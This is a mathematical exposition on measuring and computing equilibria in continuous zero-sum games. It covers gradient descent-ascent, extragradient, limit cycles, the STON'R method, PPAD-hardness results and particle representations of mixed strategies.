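In the circle game, the best replies to the pure pair $(\tfrac38,\tfrac18)$ give payoffs of 2 and −2, as calculated earlier, so the pair's error is $2-(-2)=4$. No pure pair has a smaller error, because the first term is never below the pure min-max, which is 2, and the second is never above the pure max-min, which is −2. In any game where some strategies attain these two values, the gap between them is the smallest error a pure pair can have.

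Now let the x-player choose $\tfrac38$ or $\tfrac78$ with equal probability, and the y-player $\tfrac18$ or $\tfrac58$. The two points of each mixture are half a turn apart, so the cosine terms cancel when averaged. The sine of the player who mixes is constant, at $-1$ for the x-player's points and $+1$ for the y-player's. What remains is

$$\int f(x,y)\,d\nu(y)=\sin(4\pi x)+1,\qquad \int f(x,y)\,d\mu(x)=\sin(4\pi y)-1.$$

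The first has minimum 0 and the second has maximum 0, so the error is $0-0=0$. This confirms that the pair is an equilibrium with value 0.

For small changes to this pair, the error grows in proportion to a change in the weights but as the square of a change in the positions. If the x-player puts 60% on $\tfrac38$ and 40% on $\tfrac78$, the y-player can earn 0.4 by always playing $\tfrac58$, so the error is 0.4. If the x-player keeps the weights equal but moves both points by 0.01, the error is only about 0.008.

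### Reading an equilibrium off two curves

For strategies in one dimension, a plot shows more than the single number does. Call the two averaged payoffs $g(x)=\int f(x,y)\,d\nu(y)$ and $h(y)=\int f(x,y)\,d\mu(x)$. Each player's curve depends only on the opponent's mixture. Since the average of $g$ over $\mu$ and the average of $h$ over $\nu$ both equal the current payoff, the error is also

$$\mathrm{NI}(\mu,\nu)=\int\big(g(x)-\min g\big)\,d\mu(x)+\int\big(\max h-h(y)\big)\,d\nu(y).$$

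The first term is the average of $g$ over the x-player's mixed strategy $\mu$ minus the minimum of $g$, and the second is the maximum of $h$ minus the average of $h$ over the y-player's mixed strategy $\nu$. For a continuous payoff, the error is zero exactly when every strategy in the support of $\mu$ minimizes $g$ and every strategy in the support of $\nu$ maximizes $h$, which is the equilibrium condition from the first section.

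In the circle game, $\sin(4\pi x)+1$ touches 0 at $\tfrac38$ and $\tfrac78$ and is positive elsewhere, while $\sin(4\pi y)-1$ touches 0 at $\tfrac18$ and $\tfrac58$ and is negative elsewhere. Wang and Chizat made the same kind of plot for a randomly generated payoff, where the curves touched the value of the game at three points per player.

The plot also shows what is wrong with a bad candidate. For the pure pair $(\tfrac38,\tfrac18)$, the x-player's point is at the bottom of its curve. The y-player's point is 4 below the top of its curve, which is at $\tfrac58$, one of the equilibrium strategies missing from the candidate.

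### A small error and a short distance

A small error does not guarantee that the strategies are near an equilibrium, nor does being near one guarantee a small error. *Breaking 1/ε Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games* (2025) relates error to distance for quantum games, whose payoffs are bilinear like those of mixed strategies. In these games, the error is at most a constant times the distance to the set of equilibria, and if the error tends to zero, so does the distance.

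The constant can be large, though. With $f(x,y)=xy$ on $[-100,100]$, the pair $(0.01,0.01)$ is very close to the equilibrium $(0,0)$ but has error 2, because each player can exploit the other's tiny deviation with an extreme reply. Kubíček and colleagues observed this in a test game where the error stayed high even though the strategies were geometrically very close to equilibrium.

Wang and Chizat prove a two-sided bound on the error for particle methods. They assume that the equilibrium is unique and uses finitely many strategies, and that each averaged-payoff curve touches the value only at those strategies and bends away from it there. Near the equilibrium, the error is then at most a constant times $r$ and at least a constant times $r^{2.5}$, where $r$ is a distance that combines the mistakes in weights and positions. In the circle game, mistakes in the weights produce errors at the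 upper end of this range, and mistakes in the positions produce errors between the two ends.

When the equilibrium is known, the distance to it is much easier to compute. Wang, Satish and colleagues (2026), in *DiffNash*, judged that approximating the error at every iteration takes too much computation in high-dimensional games. To follow convergence, they tracked the distance to equilibrium in a game between two firms choosing production levels, whose single equilibrium they could derive by hand. This works for testing an algorithm, but not for a new game whose equilibrium is unknown.

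### Small gradients and steady losses

The gradient cannot replace the two searches, even though an algorithm has to compute it anyway, because it can be zero far from equilibrium. In the circle game, the gradient is exactly zero at $(\tfrac38,\tfrac18)$, but the error there is 4, and all payoffs lie between −4 and 4. The pair is a local pure equilibrium, because the payoff curves upwards in $x$ and downwards in $y$. The y-player has to move more than a quarter of the way round the circle to do any better.

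The payoff is also a poor guide. Suppose the y-player uses the equilibrium mixture and the x-player always plays $\tfrac38$. The payoff is then 0, the value of the game, and it stays 0 if the x-player switches to $\tfrac78$. But the error is 2, because the y-player has a very good reply to $\tfrac38$, which is $\tfrac58$.

The two training losses in generative adversarial networks usually oscillate. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs* that the loss curves don't show whether the model is improving. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits until it produced only one digit. The estimated error was flat, as it would be after successful training, but it stayed above zero, so the level matters as well as the trend.

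A strategy can also look better than it is when tested against one particular opponent. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent for Leduc poker, a very small poker game, and it lost only 0.72 a game to a near-equilibrium player. Its error was 4.78, meaning that a best-responding opponent would win about 2.4 a game from it, averaged over the two seats. Equilibrium strategies are hard to exploit, but they aren't designed to exploit other players' weaknesses.

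### When the searches fall short

The searches are easy in one dimension. Wang and Chizat evaluated the averaged payoff on a grid and took the best point. In the circle game, a grid of 1,000 equally spaced points per player has a point within 0.0005 of each optimum, so the search understates each half of the error by at most 0.00003. The same spacing in ten dimensions would take $10^{30}$ points per player.

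In higher dimensions the usual substitute is gradient search, but the averaged payoff may have many local optima. The reply that a search finds can be no better than the best one, so the computed error is a lower bound on the true error. A large computed error proves that the candidate is bad, but a small one may only mean that the search failed. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, note that computing the exact error for such networks is NP-hard.

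The estimate depends heavily on where the search starts. Grnarova and colleagues started from the networks' current settings, which saves time and, if the search keeps its best point, prevents the estimate from being negative. But a search that starts where the gradient is zero doesn't move. In the circle game it would give an error of 0 for $(\tfrac38,\tfrac18)$ instead of 4. Sidheekh and colleagues add a small random displacement before searching, which lets the search escape from points that are flat but not locally optimal. It doesn't help at a local equilibrium, where their estimate remains close to zero. In the circle game the displacement would have to exceed a sixth of the circumference for the y-player's search to find the better reply.

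Random starts over the whole strategy set are safer. A gradient run from a random point on the circle finds the best reply to $x=\tfrac38$ with probability $\tfrac23$, so the chance that ten runs all miss it is about 1 in 59,000. But this method becomes unreliable if the players play 32 copies of the game at once, with the payoffs added up, and the x-player chooses $\tfrac38$ in each. The best reply then earns 64, and a run finds it only by starting in the right region in every copy, which has a chance of about 1 in 430,000. The best of 2,000 runs will usually find the best reply in only 29 or 30 copies, for a payoff of 52 or 56 instead of 64.

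Domingo-Enrich and colleagues used 2,000 randomly started gradient runs for each of the two searches, in games on spheres of up to 32 dimensions, and considered the lower bound they got precise enough. That seems right for their games, because the payoffs are quadratic in each player's own strategy, and a quadratic function on a sphere has at most one local optimum that is not global. The same number of runs would be much less reassuring for a payoff with many separate peaks.

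In finite games the true error is sometimes known, so we can measure how much a search can miss. For three deliberately poor strategies in a simplified two-player poker game, Timbers and colleagues compared a best reply learned by a neural network with one from an older search that relies on a poker rule of thumb. The figures are in big blinds per game, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.

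| Candidate | True error | Learned search | Rule-of-thumb search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Choose at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each search missed about a third of the error on one candidate and almost none on the others, so a measured difference between candidates can come from the search as much as from the strategies. Both searches give lower bounds on the error, so the larger figure is always the better estimate.

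Calculating a candidate's distance from equilibrium exactly is worth the effort where feasible. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released exact calculations for five large finite games and used them to compare learning methods over more than 7,000 training runs. Methods designed for imperfect-information games did not outperform generic policy-gradient methods, which many researchers had thought unsuitable.

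When the payoff is an average over data, as it is for generative networks, the search can also find a reply that happens to do well on the samples it used. Scoring the reply on those same samples overstates the error. Grnarova and colleagues therefore split the data into three parts, one for training the candidate, one for finding the best replies and one for scoring them.

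## Gradient descent-ascent on single strategies, and how it fails

Measuring the error of a candidate takes two full searches. It is much cheaper to let both players take small gradient steps at the same time, $x$ downhill and $y$ uphill:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,\partial_x f(x_t,y_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\,\partial_y f(x_t,y_t).$$

This is gradient descent-ascent with step size $\eta$, the usual starting point for training adversarial networks. If a step leaves the strategy set, the player moves to the nearest allowed point. As $\eta$ shrinks to zero, the iterates trace a smooth path called the flow.

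With a single player, this would be ordinary gradient descent, and with small enough steps the payoff would fall until the gradient vanished. With two players, one tries to lower the payoff while the other tries to raise it, so neither the payoff nor the iterates need converge. Even if the iterates converge, their limit may not be an equilibrium.

### Circling an equilibrium

The payoff $f(x,y)=xy$ has a pure equilibrium at the origin. One step changes $(x,y)$ to $(x-\eta y,\;y+\eta x)$, and

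$$(x-\eta y)^2+(y+\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Each step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta=0.1$, the iterates go round the origin about one and a half times in 100 steps and end 1.64 times as far away as they began. The continuous-time flow circles forever at a constant distance.

In matching pennies, both variables must stay between −1 and 1, which stops the growth but doesn't make the iterates converge. Each step either increases the distance from the origin or ends on the boundary, where every point is at least 1 away. Once the iterates are at least 1 from the origin, they therefore stay at least 1 from it. The error $|x|+|y|$ is at least as large as this distance, so it never falls below 1 again.

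This failure is easy to recognise because the gradient doesn't shrink, the strategies $x$ and $y$ oscillate with $y$ a quarter of a cycle behind $x$, and starting twice as far from the equilibrium doubles the size of the loop.

Mourrat (2026) recalls in *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics* that the flow converges if the payoff is strongly convex in $x$ and strongly concave in $y$, meaning that it curves by at least some fixed amount everywhere in each variable. For $xy+\tfrac c2(x^2-y^2)$, the discrete steps also converge if $\eta<2c/(1+c^2)$, so they have to be small when $c$ is small.

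### Averaged iterates and extragradient

When the game lacks that curvature, one remedy is to report the average of the iterates instead of the last one. After 100 steps from $(1,0)$ in the game $xy$ with $\eta=0.1$, the last iterate is 1.64 away from the equilibrium, but the average is only 0.26 away.

This works for every payoff that is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$. Let $z_t=(x_t,y_t)$, let $z=(x,y)$ be any fixed pair, and suppose the norm of the gradient is at most $G$.

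1. Expanding the square of one step, and then using convexity in $x$ and concavity in $y$, gives
$$f(x_t,y)-f(x,y_t)\;\le\;\frac{|z_t-z|^2-|z_{t+1}-z|^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$
2. Averaged over $T$ steps, the differences of squares cancel except for the first and the last. If no pair is further than $D$ from the start, the right-hand side is at most $D^2/(2\eta T)+\eta G^2/2$.
3. By convexity and concavity again, the left-hand side is at least $f(\bar x,y)-f(x,\bar y)$, where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages. For the worst choice of $x$ and $y$, this is the Nikaido-Isoda error of $(\bar x,\bar y)$.

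The best step size is $\eta = D/(G\sqrt T)$, which gives an error of at most $DG/\sqrt T$. In matching pennies, starting from $(1,0)$, this bound is about 0.03 after 10,000 steps. The step size has to shrink as $T$ grows. If $x$ and $y$ are unbounded in the game $xy$ and $\eta$ stays at 0.1, the average is about 1.4 away from the equilibrium after 1,000 steps, farther than after 100.

Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2022) point out in *STay-ON-the-Ridge* that step 3 fails without convexity. In the circle game, the x-player's two equilibrium strategies are $\tfrac38$ and $\tfrac78$. Their average is $\tfrac58$, where the x-player's own sine term is highest.

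Extragradient, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976, makes the last iterate converge instead. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial point, returns to the old point and steps from there using the new gradient. In the game $xy$, the trial point is $(x-\eta y,\;y+\eta x)$ and the actual step leads to

$$\big(x-\eta(y+\eta x),\;\;y+\eta(x-\eta y)\big)=\big((1-\eta^2)x-\eta y,\;\;(1-\eta^2)y+\eta x\big).$$

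Each step now multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1-\eta^2+\eta^4}$, which is less than 1 for any $\eta$ between 0 and 1. With $\eta=0.1$, 100 steps reduce the distance to 61% of its initial value, and reducing it to 1% takes 926 steps. With the best step size, about 0.71, reaching 1% takes 33 steps. Each step requires two gradient evaluations.

The formula also shows that extragradient on $xy$ takes exactly the same steps as plain gradient descent-ascent on $xy+\tfrac\eta2(x^2-y^2)$. The trial step adds the curvature that $xy$ lacks in each variable, and this curvature causes the inward pull. The curvature is proportional to the length of the trial step, so a short trial step adds very little.

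As Mourrat notes, extragradient finds an equilibrium for any convex-concave payoff that has one. For these payoffs, circling is a solved problem.

### Stopping at a false answer

In the circle game, gradient descent-ascent does stop. The second derivatives of the payoff are

$$\partial_{xx}f=-8\pi^2\cos(2\pi(x+y))-16\pi^2\sin(4\pi x),\qquad \partial_{yy}f=-8\pi^2\cos(2\pi(x+y))-16\pi^2\sin(4\pi y).$$

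At each of the four pairs built from the equilibrium strategies, both first derivatives are zero.

| Pair | Payoff | $\partial_{xx}f$ | $\partial_{yy}f$ | Gain from jumping half a turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3/8, 1/8) | −2 | 24π² | −8π² | y-player gains 4 |
| (7/8, 5/8) | −2 | 24π² | −8π² | y-player gains 4 |
| (3/8, 5/8) | 2 | 8π² | −24π² | x-player gains 4 |
| (7/8, 1/8) | 2 | 8π² | −24π² | x-player gains 4 |

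The signs of the second derivatives show that all four pairs, including $(\tfrac38,\tfrac18)$, are strict local pure equilibria, and each attracts nearby iterates. With $\eta=0.001$, the distance from the iterates to the pair they approach eventually shrinks by about 16% a step, so the method appears to converge very well.

Almost every starting point leads to one of these pairs. The game has twelve other stationary points, and all of them repel in at least one direction. The flow has no closed orbits, because with $s=2\pi(x+y)$ and $d=2\pi(x-y)$ the quantity $\cos d/\sin s+\ln|\tan(s/2)|$ stays constant along every path, and none of its level curves is closed. By symmetry, each pair attracts a quarter of the starting points. Extragradient with small steps has the same stationary points and stops at the same pairs.

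A second run can reveal this failure. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same payoff, so if one run ends with a payoff of −2 and another with 2, at least one of them did not find an equilibrium. If the runs agree, we still have to estimate the error.

Gradient descent-ascent can converge to a point that is not even a local equilibrium. In *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) construct zero-sum games in which gradient play is attracted to points where some player could gain by a small move. One example is $f(x,y)=x^2+2xy+\tfrac12y^2$. The origin attracts the flow because the x-player's reactions are strong enough to pull both strategies towards it. But with $x=0$ the y-player receives $\tfrac12y^2$, so the origin is the y-player's worst choice. The second derivative reveals the failure here, since $\partial_{yy}f=1$ and this derivative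 cannot be positive at a maximum in $y$.

Gradient descent-ascent does even worse on the game $(x-y)^2$ on $[0,1]$. Each step moves both players by the same amount in the same direction, because the x-player moves toward y and the y-player moves away from x. From $(0.6,0.5)$, both decrease together until y reaches 0, and x then keeps decreasing toward it. The run converges to $(0,0)$, where the gradient is zero and the error is 1, the largest possible in this game and up from 0.36 at the start.

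### Loops and traps behind a network

The players in a generative adversarial network choose probabilities indirectly, by choosing weights. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, model this with hidden bilinear games. In these games, the payoff comes from an ordinary table, but each player's probabilities are smooth functions of parameters the player chooses.

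Suppose there are two strategies a side, the players use their first strategy with probabilities $p(\theta)$ and $q(\phi)$, and the table's only equilibrium is a mixed one, $(p^*,q^*)$. Under the flow, the probabilities change at the rates

$$\dot p=-v\,|\nabla p|^2\,(q-q^*),\qquad \dot q=v\,|\nabla q|^2\,(p-p^*),$$

where $v$ is a constant that depends on the table (4 in matching pennies). It follows that

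$$H=\int_{p^*}^{p}\frac{z-p^*}{|\nabla p|^2}\,dz+\int_{q^*}^{q}\frac{z-q^*}{|\nabla q|^2}\,dz$$

never changes, because its rate of change is $-v(p-p^*)(q-q^*)+v(q-q^*)(p-p^*)=0$. Inside each integral, the gradient is the one at the point of the player's path where the probability equals $z$. $H$ is zero only at the equilibrium, so the flow can't reach it from anywhere else. Flokas and colleagues prove that the path is a closed loop, provided that neither player starts at a stationary point of their own function and that both can reach the equilibrium probabilities by following their gradients. Over time, the averages of $p$ and $q$ converge to $p^*$ and $q^*$. These are averages of the probabilities, which is not the same as averaging the parameters.

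With more strategies, the paths can be more complicated than loops. If separate parameters control each probability through a sigmoid function (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1), and the hidden game has an equilibrium that uses every strategy, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point again and again. This is called Poincaré recurrence. Flokas and colleagues show that $H$ never decreases when the steps are discrete, so the iterates can't converge to the equilibrium unless they start there.

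The functions can also trap the players. Suppose that in hidden matching pennies $p(\theta)$ has a local maximum of 0.3 and the x-player starts near it. The y-player does best by always showing tails, and its gradient leads there if $q(\phi)$ can fall to 0. The x-player would then do better showing heads more often, but it is stuck at 0.3 and loses 40 cents a round on average. Flokas and colleagues prove that the set of starting points that lead to such traps can have positive size, both for the flow and for discrete steps.

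### A loop that attracts

In the games so far, the loops either surrounded a mixed equilibrium or came from a payoff with no curvature. Pethick, Latafat and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping limit cycles*, built a game that has a pure equilibrium and curvature around it, but in which a loop attracts many of the paths. The payoff is

$$f(x,y)=xy+\psi(x)-\psi(y),\qquad \psi(z)=\tfrac{2}{21}z^6-\tfrac13z^4+\tfrac13z^2,$$

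with both strategies between $-\tfrac43$ and $\tfrac43$. Since $\psi$ is zero at 0 and positive everywhere else, $f(x,0)\ge 0\ge f(0,y)$ and the origin is a pure equilibrium. Paths that start close to it converge to it.

Further out, the slope of $\psi$ changes sign and the players overshoot. The $xy$ term only rotates the path, so the distance $r$ from the origin changes according to

$$r\,\dot r=-x\,\psi'(x)-y\,\psi'(y).$$

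If we ignore the walls, paths move outward everywhere on the circle $r=\sqrt{3/2}\approx1.22$ and inward everywhere on the circle $r=2$, so a path between the two circles stays between them. There is no stationary point in that region, so by the Poincaré-Bendixson theorem for flows in the plane, it contains a loop that attracts nearby paths. A second loop, closer to the origin, repels paths and keeps those outside it from reaching the origin.

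With an attracting loop, unlike the circling in $xy$, runs from different starting points end on the same loop and return to it after small disturbances. The average along the loop need not be an equilibrium.

Extragradient can still escape the loop if its steps are long enough. In experiments by Pethick and colleagues, every extragradient variant with constant steps reached the origin. When they added noise to the gradients and shrank both steps over time, as is standard with noisy gradients, the method ended up on the loop. This fits the calculation for $xy$, where the inward pull is proportional to the trial step. As the trial step shrinks, the pull disappears and the method follows the flow. Keeping the trial step long and shrinking only the second step restored convergence.

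They also prove convergence under a condition that limits how strongly the gradient steps may lead away from the equilibrium. The game above satisfies this condition, but a similar game that Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher published in 2021 does not. On that game, standard extragradient went to an attracting loop. A variant that uses the local curvature to take longer trial steps escaped the loop and converged to about $(0.08,\,0.41)$. That point is not an equilibrium, because the payoff curves upwards in $y$ there and the y-player can gain about 0.3 by moving to 1.3.

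### Cycling without any false optima

It would be natural to blame the extra hills and valleys for these loops. Mourrat shows that they can arise without any. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition requires that, for some constant $C$,

$$f(z)-\min f\;\le\;C\,|\nabla f(z)|^2 .$$

Under this condition every stationary point is a global minimum, and gradient descent converges to one exponentially fast, even if the function is not convex. The two-sided version requires the condition for $f$ as a function of $x$ and for $-f$ as a function of $y$, with the same constant for every choice by the opponent. Gradient steps then solve each player's problem quickly when the opponent's strategy is fixed, and any stationary point of $f$ is a pure equilibrium.

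Mourrat starts with closed loops and constructs a smooth payoff on a square so that the flow follows them from a whole region of starting points, even though the payoff satisfies the two-sided condition and has only one equilibrium, at the origin.

1. Near the origin, the payoff is $\tfrac\gamma2x^2+xy-\tfrac\gamma2y^2$ with $\gamma\approx0.2531$, so paths that start there converge.
2. Further out, the flow should keep the quantity $E=3x^4+4x^3y+6x^2y^2-4xy^3+3y^4$ constant. The curves on which $E$ is constant are tilted squares with rounded corners, so paths that follow them go round and round.
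3. Along the flow, $E$ changes at the rate $-\partial_xE\,\partial_xf+\partial_yE\,\partial_yf$. This is zero if the contour lines of $f$ run in the direction $(-\partial_xE,\partial_yE)$, so Mourrat draws the contour lines first.
4. Each contour line, except those that run into the origin, crosses one of the lines $y=-\gamma x$ and $x=\gamma y$ exactly once. The payoff along the whole contour is the value of the formula from step 1 at the crossing.

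The line $y=-\gamma x$ then contains the x-player's best response to each $y$, and the line $x=\gamma y$ contains the y-player's best response to each $x$. Since the payoff has a single valley or a single peak in each player's strategy, it satisfies Sion's condition, which guarantees that a pure equilibrium exists but not that gradient steps find it.

Replacing $f$ with $e^{\beta f}/\beta$ for a large enough $\beta$ also makes the payoff strongly convex in $x$. At each point, this multiplies both players' speeds by the same positive factor, so the paths are the same loops. Strong convexity for one player and the PL condition for the other are therefore not enough to guarantee convergence.

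The result covers only the flow. Mourrat expects the same of discrete steps, but there is no proof yet. The loops don't attract nearby paths, so a small push moves the path to a neighbouring loop. Earlier work that Mourrat cites shows that the path does converge under the two-sided condition if one player moves much faster than the other.

### Staying on the ridge

All the methods so far can get trapped. Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues proposed STay-ON-the-Ridge (STON'R) as the first method guaranteed to reach a local equilibrium of a smooth payoff that is neither convex in $x$ nor concave in $y$. Both players choose points in a box. The method treats a coordinate as satisfied if the player who controls it has no first-order gain from changing it, either because the slope is zero or because the edge of the box blocks the only direction that would help.

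1. Start in the corner where every coordinate is at its lowest value.
2. Move the first coordinate until it is satisfied.
3. Move the next coordinate, and adjust the earlier ones so that they stay satisfied. This requires second derivatives.
4. If a wall blocks the way, go back to an earlier coordinate and carry on from there.

One of their test games has the payoff

$$f(x,y)=-xy-\tfrac1{20}y^2+\tfrac1{10}S\!\left(\tfrac{x^2+y^2}{2}\right)y^2,\qquad S(u)=3u^2-2u^3,$$

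on the square from −1 to 1, with a pure equilibrium at the origin. From a distant start, gradient descent-ascent and extragradient moved out towards the boundary. STON'R starts at $(-1,-1)$, where a wall already blocks the x-player. It moves $y$ up to 0, where the x-player's slope vanishes. From there it has to keep that slope at zero, which means moving along the line $y=0$, and it reaches the origin after two straight moves.

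Daskalakis and colleagues prove convergence by considering all the points at which the method could begin a new stage. Under three technical assumptions, there are finitely many such points, and each has at most one successor and at most one predecessor. The starting corner has no predecessor, so the path can't revisit any of these points. It must therefore end, which can happen only where every coordinate is satisfied. The proof doesn't rely on any quantity improving along the path, and the number of satisfied coordinates can fall.

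Such an endpoint may still be a poor answer, because the conditions are only first-order. In the game $(x-y)^2$, the starting corner $(0,0)$ already satisfies them, so STON'R stops there without moving, even though the pair has error 1. Kosohorská and colleagues extended the method to games that have any number of players and need not be zero-sum. The convergence proof still holds because it doesn't depend on the number of players or the sum of the payoffs. They describe the limits as first-order Nash equilibria, from which no player has a first-order gain. In one of their games, an attacker tries to evade a statistical test, and with three data points the method stopped at a local equilibrium where the attacker could do better by jumping to 0. They suggest running STON'R first and then checking whether each player is making a best response.

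### Why local equilibria are hard to find

STON'R has no useful bound on the length of its path, for a reason that comes from the 2020 paper by Daskalakis and colleagues that also showed how hard it is to decide whether a pure equilibrium exists. The paper studied approximate local equilibria, pairs from which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving a distance of at most $\delta$. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and $\delta<\sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$, such a pair always exists. Even $(x-y)^2$ has one, because the y-player gains less than $\varepsilon$ by moving at most $\delta$ away from $x$. Finding such a pair is equivalent to finding a point that gradient descent-ascent leaves almost unchanged.

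They proved that this problem is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution is guaranteed to exist because a path must end. Imagine a network with an astronomical number of nodes, each with at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and a simple rule for finding a node's neighbours. One node has an arrow out but none in, and the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. Following the arrows works, as it does in STON'R, but may take exponentially long, and nobody knows a general method that avoids this. Finding Nash equilibria of games that aren't zero-sum is equally hard.

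A second result doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about complexity classes. A method that learns about $f$ only by asking for its value and gradient at chosen points may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the dimension. For minimisation, the number needed to find an approximate local minimum is proportional to $L/\varepsilon$, whatever the dimension. Minimisation avoids the exponential growth because the value falls along the way and so measures progress. When one player pushes the payoff up and the other pushes it down, the same values can recur along a long path, or the path can close into a loop.

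The hard examples in the 2020 proof constrain the two players jointly, so one player's choice limits what the other can do. The proof therefore doesn't cover ordinary games, where each player chooses independently. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) closes this gap by proving that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each player freely chooses a point in a cube.

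Hardness proofs for games usually make one player imitate the other, which is an obstacle in a zero-sum game because if one player gains by moving closer, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni avoid this problem by encoding two hard problems in one payoff. The first is a circuit in which the distance between the players' variables at each node represents a 0 or a 1. At any local equilibrium, either these distances solve the circuit, or the players are close together at a node where they should be far apart, and their position there solves the second problem. In both cases, a fast method for finding local equilibria would solve a problem believed to be hard.

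These are worst-case results, and many particular games are easy to solve. But they imply that no fast method works for every smooth payoff unless all PPAD problems can be solved quickly.

### When there is no pure equilibrium to find

Longer trial steps, different speeds for the two players, and STON'R are all ways of searching for a pair of single strategies. If the game has a pure equilibrium, they may find it where plain gradient steps fail. In the circle game they can't improve on the false answer at $(\tfrac38,\tfrac18)$, because no pure pair has a smaller error.

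Each of the four stopping pairs attracts a quarter of the starting points, so over many runs half of the x-players end at $\tfrac38$ and half at $\tfrac78$, while the y-players split evenly between $\tfrac18$ and $\tfrac58$. The two players' endpoint distributions are exactly the mixed equilibrium, even though each run fails on its own.

This is a coincidence that comes from the game's symmetry. The share of runs that end at a strategy depends on the size of the region of starting points that lead there, while the strategy's equilibrium probability depends on the opponent's payoffs, and the two generally differ. Each x-player in these runs responds to a single y-player, but in the mixed equilibrium it must respond to all of them at once.

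## Representing a mixed strategy by particles

Instead of running many separate pairs of strategies, we can give each player many strategies at once and let each one respond to all of the opponent's. The x-player holds strategies $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with probabilities $a_1,\dots,a_n$ that add up to 1, and the y-player holds $y_1,\dots,y_m$ with probabilities $b_1,\dots,b_m$. A strategy with its weight is a particle, and a player's cloud of particles is a mixed strategy. To get the expected payoff, multiply the payoff of each x-particle against each y-particle by their two weights, and add up the results over all $nm$ pairs:

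$$F_{n,m}=\sum_{i,j}f(x_i,y_j)\,a_i\,b_j.$$

With one particle per player, this is the original game. With more, gradient descent moves each x-particle down the averaged payoff $g(x)=\sum_j b_jf(x,y_j)$. The x-particles don't affect one another directly, because $g$ depends only on the opponent's particles. Each step takes $nm$ gradient evaluations per player, or 10,000 with 100 particles per player. Storing 100 particles in ten dimensions with their weights takes only 1,100 numbers.

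### Why a cloud can have an equilibrium when a point has none

When the players choose distributions over strategies, the game is bilinear, and it has a solution whenever the payoff is continuous and the strategy sets are compact. If some mixed equilibrium uses at most $n$ strategies for the x-player and $m$ for the y-player, clouds of $n$ and $m$ particles placed on those strategies can represent it. Neither player can gain by switching to any other distribution, so neither can gain by switching to another cloud. The two clouds are therefore a pure equilibrium of the particle game, in which each player's strategy is a whole cloud.

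Conversely, a pure equilibrium of the particle game is a mixed equilibrium of the original game. Each player can put all of their particles on one point, so if no other cloud does better, no single strategy does either. The particle version of the circle game has no pure equilibrium with one particle per player, but it has one with two.

Stein and colleagues proved that separable games always have an equilibrium with finite support. In other continuous games, finite mixtures can come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, and *The Reverse Mathematics of Mixed Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2026) proves that their probabilities can always be rational. Because rational probabilities have a common denominator, equally weighted particles can represent such a mixture exactly, with several particles at the same point where needed.

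### The problem is nonconvex again

$F_{n,m}$ is linear in the weights, but the positions enter through $f$, so the problem need not be convex in them. In the circle game, for example, the x-clouds $(\tfrac38,\tfrac78)$ and $(\tfrac78,\tfrac38)$, each with equal weights, are the same equilibrium strategy with the particle labels swapped. If the problem were convex, their average would also be a solution, but the average puts both particles at $\tfrac58$, which is not an equilibrium strategy.

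The guarantees for convex-concave payoffs don't carry over to particle coordinates. Averaging the distributions over all steps instead is valid because the payoff is bilinear in them, but it requires storing every particle from every step. With 100 particles and 30,000 steps, that is 3 million particles. Wang and Chizat consider this too much memory when each particle is large, such as a neural network.

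Particles can also still get stuck at points that are not equilibria. A local equilibrium over distributions is also global, but a cloud of particles can only move probability to places where it already has particles, or to nearby points. If all the x-particles are at $\tfrac38$ and all the y-particles are at $\tfrac18$, the clouds behave like the single pair $(\tfrac38,\tfrac18)$ and stay there with an error of 4, however many particles there are.

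How much of this matters depends on what the particles may do. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues study the system

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=-\gamma\,\nabla g(x_i),\qquad \frac{da_i}{dt}=-\alpha\,a_i\,\big(g(x_i)-F_{n,m}\big),$$

with the signs reversed for the y-player. A particle moves downhill at a speed set by $\gamma$. It also gains weight, at a rate set by $\alpha$, if it does better than its cloud's average, and loses weight if it does worse. Setting either constant to zero gives a simpler method.

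### Fixed positions and changing weights

With $\gamma=0$, the particles stay where they start, and the game becomes a payoff table over the starting points. This is the safest design because the average of the weights over the steps converges to an equilibrium of the table. Storing that average needs no extra particles, since the positions never change.

Using a grid limits resolution. With ten equally spaced points per player, the circle game has a grid equilibrium in which the x-player mixes 0.4 and 0.9 and the y-player mixes 0.1 and 0.6. Its error in the full game is about 0.10. With 100 points per player, the error is about 0.004.

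A grid with spacing $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions has about $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ points, which is the number Wang and Chizat give for an error of order $\varepsilon$. For $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, each player's grid has $10^{10}$ points, and a full payoff table would have $10^{20}$ entries.

The count assumes only that the payoff has a bounded slope. At a best reply inside the strategy set, the slope is zero, so if the curvature is also bounded, moving the reply to the nearest grid point changes the payoff by only about the square of the spacing. A spacing of $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is then enough, up to constants, and the example needs about $10^5$ points. But this only halves the exponent, and in 20 dimensions the grid again needs about $10^{10}$ points.

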